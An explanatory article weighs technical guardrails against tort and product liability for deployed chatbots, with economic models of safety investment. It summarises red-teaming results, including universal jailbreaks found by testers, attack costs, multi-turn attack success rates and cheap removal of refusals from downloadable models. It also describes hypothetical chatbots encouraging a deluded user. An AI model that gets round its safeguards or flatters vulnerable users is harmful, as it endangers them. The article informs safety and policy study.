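# Guardrails and legal liability as ways to keep deployed language models safe

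## What are guardrails and liability, and in what sense do they compete?

A guardrail is a technical measure that limits what a deployed language model says or does. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm. Providers, the companies that develop language models and offer them to the public or to other businesses, have mostly built guardrails voluntarily. Courts have only recently begun to hear claims that a provider should pay because its chatbot injured someone. Some lawyers and economists want to improve safety through such claims, which would make providers pay for harm but let them choose their own guardrails. Others want the state to require precautions before anyone gets hurt, and many want both.

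### One conversation and the points where a guardrail can act

Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy tells a chatbot over several weeks that he wants to die, and one night asks it about methods. The chatbot's provider has several chances to change what happens.

Providers do safety training before they release a model. At first, the model continues text in whatever way its training data makes likely. People, or another model, then compare alternative replies to difficult messages, and the provider adjusts the model to make the better replies more probable. In the boy's case, the better reply declines the request, responds with concern and urges him to talk to someone. This training changes how likely each reply is but does not install a rule that the software must follow, so providers add layers of protection outside the model.

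An age check happens at sign-up. The provider can ask for a birth date, estimate age from the way a person writes, or require an identity document, and can then turn minors away or move them to a version with tighter settings. Minors can get past the first check by entering a false birth date, and requiring a document means that every adult gives up some privacy.

An input filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores each message for signs of danger before the chatbot answers. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the message, sends a fixed reply or hands the conversation to a model with stricter instructions. A low threshold catches more teenagers in trouble, but it also stops a student writing an essay on suicide prevention. An output filter scores the reply in the same way, sometimes while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off. This helps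 when the question looks harmless, for instance when a teenager presents it as research for a story.

Account monitoring covers weeks of messages instead of single ones. No single message may cross the threshold, but forty nights of messages would alarm anyone who read them together. Software can flag the account, and staff can then review it, restrict it or notify a parent. The remaining guardrail is referral to human help, which matters because a refusal alone keeps the information from the boy without helping him with the problem. A referral can give him a crisis line number or a link to a counsellor or, in an emergency, involve a call to someone who can reach him.

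The provider controls only some of these measures. A deployer, meaning a business that builds a provider's model into its own product, may choose its own age check, filters and chatbot persona. When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, the provider's filters and monitoring do not apply. Only the safety training remains, and further training can undo it.

No provider can promise a perfect filter for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. The proof applies to models that can produce any finite string of text. A ban on a fixed list of phrases meets the condition, but nobody knows how to write such an algorithm for a ban on "advice that would endanger this reader". The theorem does not give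 an error rate for real systems or show that guardrails are ineffective.

### The same harm in court

Now suppose the boy dies and his parents sue. They would rely on tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States, judges have made most of this law, state by state. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explained that tort law applies to new technologies without any new statute because it gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take that care. To win a negligence claim, the parents would have to establish duty, breach, causation and damages.

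Duty means that the provider owed their son care. For bodily injury this is usually the easier part to prove, since the duty extends to anyone the activity foreseeably puts at risk. But negligence law protects against purely emotional or financial harm only in narrow circumstances, as Ramakrishnan pointed out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a chatbot drew a teenager into sexualised conversation and caused severe distress but no physical injury, the teenager might have no claim in negligence.

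Breach means that the provider fell short of reasonable care, which depends partly on its guardrails. The parents' lawyers would ask which measures the provider had, what its own tests had shown and what its competitors were doing. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they give great weight to a departure from industry standards. In the American system, a jury normally makes the final decision about whether the provider took reasonable care.

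To prove causation, the parents must show that a sensible filter, which the provider lacked, would probably have prevented the death. The provider may answer that the boy would have found the same information elsewhere. It may also argue that the injury was unforeseeable, which, if accepted, typically defeats a claim.

Damages are the money a court awards for a loss. Compensatory damages are meant to make up for the injury. Punitive damages exceed the victim's loss in order to punish or deter, and courts traditionally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and a claim that does go to judgment can take years or even decades.

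Strict liability drops breach from the list, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates the rule with rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger, both of which the neighbour must pay for even after taking every sensible precaution. If the rule covered chatbots, the boy's parents could win by proving causation and loss, without any evidence about filters or testing. Courts apply strict liability to activities they judge abnormally dangerous and seldom add new ones, but legislatures could extend it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, but only for catastrophes, so it would not help the parents.

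Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products, offers another route. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law many courts follow, set out three kinds of defect in 1998:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure of an individual item from its intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle. The maker is liable however careful it was. Copies of a program are normally identical, so this kind rarely suits software, though an update that accidentally switched off a self-harm filter might qualify.
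- A design defect is a flaw in the intended design, so that every unit has it. Plaintiffs often prove it by pointing to a safer design at reasonable cost. For a chatbot, that could be the same chatbot with the guardrail it lacked.
- A failure to warn is the absence of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. A provider might know, for example, that its safeguards weaken in long conversations and not tell parents.

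Under the 1998 summary, product liability is really strict only for manufacturing defects, though people often describe all of it that way. Claims about design and warnings depend on what was reasonable, which brings them close to negligence. It is also unclear whether product liability applies to software at all, since Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Software developers have long had what Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* called an implicit "liability wall", and it is not yet clear how much of that protection will remain for language models.

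### A precaution and a reason to pay for it

An output filter acts during the conversation, whereas a court awards damages years later. Liability can protect the boy only by influencing the provider's managers before the conversation, when they decide whether a better filter is worth the engineers' time, the slower replies and the loss of annoyed users. The effect of expected legal costs on that decision is called deterrence. It depends on whether the managers expect to be sued and whether the company has enough money to lose.

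A guardrail is a precaution, and liability is an incentive that a provider may well need before it will adopt one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) makes the same distinction between technical methods for managing risk and the economic incentives that determine whether anyone develops and uses them, and notes that researchers have given the incentives less attention. In its mathematical model, one provider supplies several competing firms, and the pursuit of profit can lead both the provider and the firms to invest in safety. Liability therefore adds to whatever incentive the market already supplies. It can also be used alongside a regulator's fine for breaking a safety rule, which a company may have to pay even if nobody was hurt.

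Guardrails and liability can work together, as brakes and lawsuits do in car safety. The disagreement is about who decides which guardrails are enough. One such decision is whether a chatbot must stop when a user describes a plan for suicide and connect him to a person.

A legislature or regulator can issue a safety mandate, a rule that requires stated precautions before any harm occurs. Every provider then knows what to build, though the rule may suit some products badly and may soon be out of date. A court applying negligence law decides after the harm, and for one case, whether the provider took enough care. It has all the evidence the failure produced, but hindsight distorts its judgment. Under strict liability, no outsider has to decide which precautions are worth taking. The provider pays for the harm regardless, so it has reason to compare the cost of a safety feature with the harm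 it expects the feature to prevent.

"Liability" thus covers two different arrangements, strict liability and negligence, and its advocates do not always specify which they mean. Only strict liability leaves the choice of guardrails entirely to the provider. Under negligence, a court still judges them, though later than a regulator would. Neither arrangement requires anyone to settle the acceptable level of risk beforehand. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, this is liability's chief advantage over an approval system like the one for prescription drugs, in which officials must separate acceptable from unacceptable risks while experts still disagree about them.

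### Three positions

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the clearest case for putting liability first. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, that liability corrects this directly, and that other instruments should "plug the gaps". He favours strict liability and would also require developers to carry insurance. A more combative version of this view has support in American politics. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wants product liability to discipline AI instead of an approval regime.

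*We need to be able to sue AI companies*, a 2025 essay for general readers in The Argument, predicted that companies liable for their models' part in crimes and scams would "work quite hard" to prevent them. The essay offers this as a suspicion, without evidence. In the magazine's own poll, 79% of respondents thought companies should definitely or probably be liable when following a chatbot's advice leads to harm, and about 75% wanted chatbots that give medical advice held to the standards of licensed advisers. The poll measures how popular liability is, not whether it works. Liability can also lead to too many guardrails as well as too few, and the essay includes a good objection of this kind to its own position. A provider liable for all medical advice would probably stop its chatbot from giving any, including the advice to go to an emergency room at once.

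According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026), the prospect of paying for harm may be "one of the strongest incentives" for preventing it, because it gives companies a financial reason to test for risks and build protections before release. The article presents liability as one legal tool among several and does not propose that it replace regulation. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while norms of reasonable safety practice are still forming. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

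Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, draw nearly the opposite lesson from computer security and want rules set in advance to play the main role. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argued that companies facing lawsuits over data breaches bought insurance, but insurers couldn't measure how secure a client was and mostly set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security earned little reward. They recommend duties to report harms and to carry out audits and tests. They do not ask the state to prescribe particular filters, so even this position leaves much of the engineering to providers. A month later, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) took a milder position. They accepted that liability can be useful for some AI risks and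 that insurers may cope well with self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and easy to count.

Others see no need to choose between regulation and liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues would pick regulation if they had to, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation exists and to supplement it afterwards. Ramakrishnan, one of the three co-authors, argued in a 2024 newspaper article that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but by 2026 had concluded that advance regulation was "urgently required" because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging. For chatbots, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) asks Congress for both safety-by-design requirements and a legal duty of care toward minors. It argues that existing child-safety features are largely voluntary and that companies can quietly withdraw them.

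The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, objects mainly to the use of liability as an argument against regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) answered Sacks by pointing to aviation, which has both liability and regulation. Senator Josh Hawley had made the same argument as Sacks at a Senate hearing in May 2023, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. By September 2026, according to Marcus, Hawley had become a champion of both.

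## How well do guardrails work, and how much safety do providers buy without liability?

The best guardrails now make a model hard to misuse, and they cost little to run, but providers vary greatly in whether they use them. This variation matters to the argument about liability because lawsuits would add little safety if the market already rewarded it well enough.

### What the tests have found

Most published tests measure how hard it is to make a model do something its provider has forbidden. Testers call a successful attempt a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the effort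 varied widely. Between two leading systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from four leading models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000, but they defeated the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Overall, the cost varied more than a hundredfold. A cost of $14,000 would not stop a well-funded group, but it would deter many people who would try a cheaper attack.

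The most detailed figures on a single guardrail come from the company that made it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first filter, a detector called a linear probe, runs on every conversation. It uses very little compute and reads the internal calculations that the model already makes as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, a small language model that examines the reply together with the question. The system then combines the two filters' scores to decide whether to stop the reply.

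Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on this system and found one serious weakness. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. The rate fell from roughly 19 per million attempts to 5, although a rate based on one success is very uncertain. None of these testers found an attack that got the system to answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, experts outside the testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

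Evading filters can also make a model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues used two kinds of attack to get a model to answer graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They remained concerned because the gap suggested that attackers could find methods that weakened the model less.

The cost of this protection has fallen. Anthropic's first version, from 2025, added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system in the background on a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05%, or about one request in 2,000. The new design does not explain the whole improvement, since their own updated version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The larger gain is in computing, where the new filters need 3.5% as much as that updated version did. (This is a share of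 the old filters' cost, not of the cost of running the model.)

These figures apply to a subject where guardrails have an unusual advantage. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for the details of making a nerve agent, whereas students, nurses and worried parents all ask about suicide. The AI Security Institute noted that misuse may be easier to block without hindering ordinary users when few harmless requests resemble it. Its testers often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk for FAR.AI, put the time needed to find a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

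### Harms that filters miss

Unlike an attacker, the fifteen-year-old in the earlier example was not trying to get past the safeguards, and neither is someone who follows bad medical advice. Filters work best when harmful content has a recognisable form. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski of Luminos.AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, gave two examples of what filters can miss. These were plausible but inaccurate financial guidance and unintended discrimination against a protected group, neither of which need contain a banned word. The tools available to deployers in 2024 had similar gaps. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, compared six guardrail packages and found that all six dealt with toxic language, but only one with legality and only one with privacy.

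Long conversations are even harder for guardrails to handle. Suppose a man becomes convinced over several weeks that he has discovered a hidden law of physics, and the chatbot keeps encouraging him. Each reply is friendly and unremarkable on its own. The harm comes from the combined effect of the replies and from facts about the man that he may never have mentioned. A filter for weapons recipes or abuse would detect nothing, and one strict enough to block all encouragement would spoil the product for everyone else.

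Tests with hostile users give some idea of how much the length of a conversation matters. In *proprietary problems*, Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 commercial models. Attacks in a single exchange succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several turns succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. The rate rose from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, but fell for three Amazon models. A buyer who sees only single-message results could therefore rank the models wrongly. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn failure rate was about 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, and users of a deployer's product would not know which setting the deployer had chosen. These tests don't measure the harm in the physics example, because a model that resists manipulation may still flatter a deluded user.

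When a provider publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, its filters do not apply to downloaded copies. The AI Security Institute reported that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals trained into such models, and that the provider cannot repair copies it no longer hosts. Davies estimated that these models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Early evidence suggests that leaving harmful material out of the training data helps, though the institute considered it unclear how well this works in practice.

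Guardrails on closed models may therefore only delay misuse. The AI Security Institute has since found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A few months can still be valuable if software companies use them to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit.

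### Why a provider pays for safety

More capable models are not automatically harder to misuse. In data from a public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into them. A profit-seeking company needs a reason to spend those resources.

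Customers are part of the reason providers invest in safety without liability. A provider that offers a chatbot under its own name loses users and goodwill when the chatbot does something appalling. Business customers also have reputations to protect, and some are learning what to ask providers. Burt and colleagues advise them to ask which risks the guardrails don't cover and what evidence shows that they work. A public ranking like FAR.AI's helps because few buyers can test a model by attacking it themselves. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that competing developers already use, so a lack of available technology hardly explains why a company would fall below it.

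Governments also push providers toward safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were working with the US government on "a repeatable process for future model releases" after officials intervened in the release of their newest models. A provider that expects the government to delay an unsafe model has a strong reason to make it safe, because a delay immediately costs revenue. Voluntary oversight gives a weaker reason. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

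FAR.AI's results give reason to doubt that these pressures are enough. All four models came from prominent companies with reputations and business customers, yet attacks costing under $300 got past the safeguards on two of them. The pressure is weakest when the victim is not a customer. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write convincing messages to pensioners, the swindler is satisfied, and the pensioners probably never learn which model wrote the messages and have no business to withdraw from its provider. Even a customer may not punish the provider if the harm feels pleasant at the time, as constant agreement does to someone with a delusion.

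Biological weapons complicate this argument. Their victims would mostly be strangers to the provider, yet this is one of the areas that providers defend best. Providers are presumably motivated by fear of government action or of being involved in a catastrophe, and perhaps also by their staff's convictions. Blocking requests for help with biological weapons also annoys hardly any paying customers, whereas a strict filter against fraud or bad advice would turn away far more legitimate business.

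### A model of one provider and several deployers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, an October 2026 paper by Nikita Tsoy of the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, works out how much providers would invest in safety without liability. In one example, competing travel agencies use the same language model to answer customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. In the main version of the model, only the agencies bear these accident costs. The provider cares about safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

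The companies act in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety data to collect and use in training.
2. The provider bargains with each agency separately over the fee for access.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety data to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell, and prices adjust until buyers take all of it.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider makes its choice knowing how the fees, the agencies' own training and their sales will respond.

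Accidents become rarer as safety data accumulates. For each unit it sells, an agency has a cost of

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data and k is the agency's own. The cost a would remain even after perfect training, and b is the extra accident cost with no additional safety data. The exponent β sets how quickly more data helps. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the provider's data, because general examples suit an agency's work less well than examples from its own customers. Suppose ρ and β are both one half. Then 10,000 examples from the provider count as 100 of the agency's, and they cut the avoidable cost from b to a tenth of b. To halve it again, the agency has to add 300 examples of its own.

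Each further example helps less, so an agency stops when the next one would cost more than it saves. If the provider does more training, the agencies do less, but the total amount of training never falls.

Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes customers from its rivals. It ignores its rivals' losses when it decides how much to spend on safety. For five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that for every $7 one agency gains by lowering its costs, the other four lose a total of $4, so the industry gains only $3.

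This is too much safety for the industry's profit, but it may still be too little for the public. In the same example, the agencies invest slightly less than would be best for the companies and their buyers taken together. That calculation also leaves out the direct harm that an accident does to a buyer. (Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, where it usually calls for more safety. It can call for less if much of the harm is unavoidable, since safer products sell more and so cause more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.)

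The provider may invest too little because its safety data helps every agency while it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost $6 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million. If the provider can bargain for 40% of the savings, it would receive only $4 million, so it skips the training, even though the provider and agencies together would have gained a net $4 million. The agencies would be willing to pay the $6 million between them, but each bargains alone, and only after the provider has decided. The provider doesn't always invest too little, because fierce competition also lowers the amount of safety that is best for industry profit, sometimes below what the provider would choose anyway.

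### Making the provider liable in the same model

In another appendix, Tsoy makes the provider pay for accidents too. The provider then bargains with each agency over both the fee and the agency's safety training, because how much it pays now depends on how careful the agency is.

Liability can both raise and lower companies' investment in safety. It directly raises investment by making each avoidable accident cost the companies more, so they gain more by preventing it. But liability can also cover accidents that no amount of training would prevent. Paying for those makes every sale less profitable, so the companies sell less and have less reason to invest.

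In Tsoy's model, investment rises and falls with the product of the avoidable accident cost and the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the unavoidable cost of serving him. To use invented numbers, a gap of 50 cents and an avoidable cost of 2 cents give a product of 100. If liability adds 5 cents of unavoidable cost and 1 cent of avoidable cost, the product becomes 45 × 3 = 135, and investment goes up. If it adds 10 cents of unavoidable cost and only 0.2 cents of avoidable cost, the product becomes 40 × 2.2 = 88, and investment goes down. Liability therefore works best in this model when it falls on harms that better training could have prevented.

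Liability changes safety only if the provider and the agencies together have to pay for more harm than before. If a new law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and everyone's investment and profit stay the same. The swindled pensioners' losses currently cost neither company anything, so liability for those losses would be a new cost and could change the provider's behaviour.

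This result depends on a deployer paying the higher fee. The fifteen-year-old in the earlier example was using the provider's own chatbot, so the provider could not have recovered the cost from an agency. The theory of deterrence must also account for providers that victims never sue and providers that cannot pay, and Tsoy's model includes neither.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A government might prefer to set a minimum level of safety for the finished product and not regulate the provider. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, showed that this can make the product less safe than it would be with no rule. In their basic model, one provider and one deployer first agree how to share the revenue. The provider then brings the technology up to some level of safety, and the deployer can raise it further. Revenue grows in proportion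 to the final level of safety. Each company's cost is quadratic, so doubling its safety work quadruples its cost.

Laufer and colleagues set the revenue and cost parameters to one in their example. If the provider and deployer share revenue equally and there is no rule, the provider raises safety to 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

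Now a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the market was already delivering. The provider can stop doing safety work and keep its entire 0.245 share of the revenue. The deployer then has to do all the safety work, at a cost of about 0.240. Its own share of the revenue is also 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

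Without the rule, this neglect would have hurt the provider, because the deployer would have stopped at 0.25 and revenue would have halved. The rule prevents that loss by forcing the deployer to make up the difference.

The drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but other floors lower safety more. With revenue shared equally, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces final safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 has no effect. Laufer and colleagues proved that when costs are quadratic and both companies receive a share of the revenue, there is always some floor that reduces safety.

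Their remedy is to regulate both companies. If the provider has to reach a safety of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, final safety doubles and each company keeps 0.25, a third more than without a rule. An informal promise would not have achieved this, because once the provider had reached 0.5, the deployer would have made more money by stopping at 0.75. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

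*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* does not reproduce the backfiring. In that model, a floor below the level that deployers would choose anyway does nothing, and a higher floor never reduces total safety investment, although a very strict one could persuade deployers not to use the technology. The two models make different assumptions about the market:

| | *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | Laufer and colleagues |
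| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployers | Several, competing for customers | One in the basic model, with no competition |
| When the companies settle the provider's payment | After the provider's safety work | Before the provider's safety work |
| Cost of additional safety work | The same for every further example | Higher for every further step |
| Effect of a weak rule on deployers alone | None | Can lower final safety |

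Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the quadratic costs and the lack of explicit competition and bargaining in the earlier model. The timing of the payment probably matters a lot. In Tsoy's market, the agencies know if the provider has neglected safety before they agree on a fee, and they pay less if it has. In the earlier model, the provider has already secured its share of the revenue, so it can leave work to the deployer without losing any of it. A deployer that tests a finished model before signing a contract is closer to Tsoy's case, while one tied to a long revenue-sharing agreement is closer to the case in which a weak rule backfires.

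Both results come from theoretical models whose quantities were not estimated from real companies' accounts. Tsoy assumes identical deployers and perfect enforcement, and excludes catastrophic harm. Laufer and colleagues reduce every kind of safety to a single number. To measure how far a real provider falls short, an economist would need to know what accidents cost its deployers and how much of any saving the provider recovers in fees.

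## How would liability change what a provider spends on safety?

In the standard economic model of liability, a firm chooses the level of care that minimises its own costs. Without liability, a provider counts only what it spends on guardrails and the business it loses when they annoy customers. Liability adds the damages it expects to pay. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of doing $100 million of damage counts as $10 million. If the provider has to pay for all the harm its language model causes, its costs match society's, so the level of care that is cheapest for the provider is also best for society. The economic model leaves out customers who pay more for safety, so it shows the effect of liability alone.

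### A choice of four guardrails

Suppose a provider releasing a chatbot can choose among four levels of guardrail. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The last three columns show the provider's own costs. The negligence column assumes that courts treat the strong guardrails as reasonable care.

| Guardrails | Cost | Expected harm | Total for society | Provider's cost, no liability | Provider's cost, strict liability | Provider's cost, negligence |
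| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Basic | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Strong | 6 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Maximum | 14 | 3 | 17 | 14 | 17 | 14 |

The strong guardrails are best for society. They cost 4 more than the basic ones and prevent another 5 of harm, whereas the maximum guardrails cost a further 8 and prevent only 2 more. The provider installs nothing without liability, but under strict liability it installs the strong guardrails because they have the lowest figure in that column, 11.

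A provider would also choose strong guardrails under negligence. Having taken reasonable care, it would owe no damages and pay only the 6 for the guardrails. With basic guardrails it would pay 2 for the guardrails and 10 in damages. The 5 of harm that remains with strong guardrails falls on the provider under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

Negligence also depends on the court judging the guardrails correctly. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, courts consider the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards, which is roughly the comparison in the table. If a court wrongly accepts the basic guardrails as reasonable, the provider spends 2 and the total for society rises to 12. If it wrongly demands the maximum, it is cheaper for the provider to install the strong guardrails and pay damages, for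 a total of 11, than to spend 14 on the maximum. In this example, only a standard that is too low leads to worse guardrails.

### Harm that never leads to a payment

In practice, providers would not pay for all the harm their models cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues gave the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company provided it. Other harms are spread across so many people that nobody loses enough to make suing worthwhile, or involve so many companies that a victim can't show which one was responsible.

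Suppose only 30% of the harm leads to a payment. Under strict liability, the provider expects to pay a total of 6 with no guardrails, 5 with basic ones and 7.5 with strong ones. Under negligence, it still expects to pay 5 with basic guardrails, but 6 with strong ones. The provider installs the basic guardrails under both rules.

More payments can go missing under negligence than under strict liability before this happens. In the example, the provider chooses the strong guardrails under strict liability only if at least 80% of the harm leads to payment, but under negligence, 40% is enough. The provider gains more from moving from basic to strong guardrails under negligence because the move frees it from damages altogether, whereas under strict liability it only halves them. This advantage depends on courts reliably clearing providers that took reasonable care.

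One remedy is to divide damages by the share of harm that leads to payment. Here that share is 0.3, so a victim who lost $300,000 would receive $1 million. The provider's expected payments return to 20, 10, 5 and 3, and it again installs the strong guardrails under either rule.

The share is hard to estimate. A family will probably discover a dead teenager's chat history, but a swindled pensioner may never find out that a chatbot wrote the messages, so one multiplier would not suit both. If a court assumes 30% when the true share is 60%, a provider under strict liability pays twice the harm it causes. It still chooses the strong guardrails, but its total cost rises from 11 to 16, and it may drop a product that was worth having. Weil would use punitive damages in a related way, to make developers pay for having risked catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

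### The decision to launch

A provider also decides whether to release the product at all. Economists distinguish the level of care, such as how safely someone drives, from the level of activity, such as how much they drive.

Suppose the chatbot is worth 8 to its provider before guardrails and damages. Under negligence, the provider spends 6 on strong guardrails and launches for a profit of 2, while the victims bear the remaining 5 of harm. Under strict liability, the provider would have to pay for that harm too, bringing its costs to 11, so it drops the product. Strict liability gives the right result here, because the chatbot costs society 11 and is worth only 8.

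The product might also bring a benefit of 5 to people who pay the provider nothing, such as the customers of a small business that used the chatbot to repair a security flaw. It would then be worth 13 to society and cost 11, so it should go ahead. The provider would launch it under negligence but still drop it under strict liability, because it can't collect the extra 5.

The better rule for launches therefore depends on whether the harm left with victims under negligence is larger than the benefit the provider can't charge for. If only 30% of the harm leads to payment, the provider launches with basic guardrails under both rules, at a cost to itself of 5. The choice between strict liability and negligence thus matters most for harms that victims can trace.

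### Can a launch be careless?

Gabriel Weil's argument for strict liability in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) starts with the questions courts leave out of negligence cases. He compares an AI developer to the driver of an SUV who runs over a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system given the knowledge available.

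In an earlier essay, Weil applied this to jailbreaks. A developer that does all the usual training and testing before release would probably not be liable if someone jailbroke the model and ran a huge internet scam with it, even if its engineers knew the guardrails were unlikely to hold.

The same narrow inquiry weakens the incentive to invent better guardrails. Suppose that research costing 1 would produce a filter that costs the same as the strong guardrails but leaves 2 of harm. Under strict liability, the research lowers the provider's total cost from 11 to 9, so the provider does it. Under negligence, the provider already owes nothing, so the research would only raise its costs from 6 to 7. Weil considers this stronger incentive to do research a major advantage of strict liability, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe and established practices may not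 be enough.

Bryan Choi, a law professor who favours negligence, partly supports this description of it. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi wrote that a reasonable developer would not have to use cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. But following industry standards would not protect a developer if the whole industry was too careless. Choi also doubted that strict liability would produce much useful research if developers don't know how to prevent harms at a reasonable cost. It would then only penalise them, which Choi accepted could appeal to critics who think AI is not ready for public release.

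Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's premise that negligence law can't cover the decision to launch, arguing that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone. Jury instructions are also broad. Under California's, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, with no distinction between how carefully someone does an activity and whether they do it at all.

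On this view, a jury could find it careless to launch a product worth 8 that costs society 11, so a negligence rule would deter the launch too. Ramakrishnan also looked for an AI developer that had argued in response to a lawsuit that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. The companies had all argued that they took reasonable precautions.

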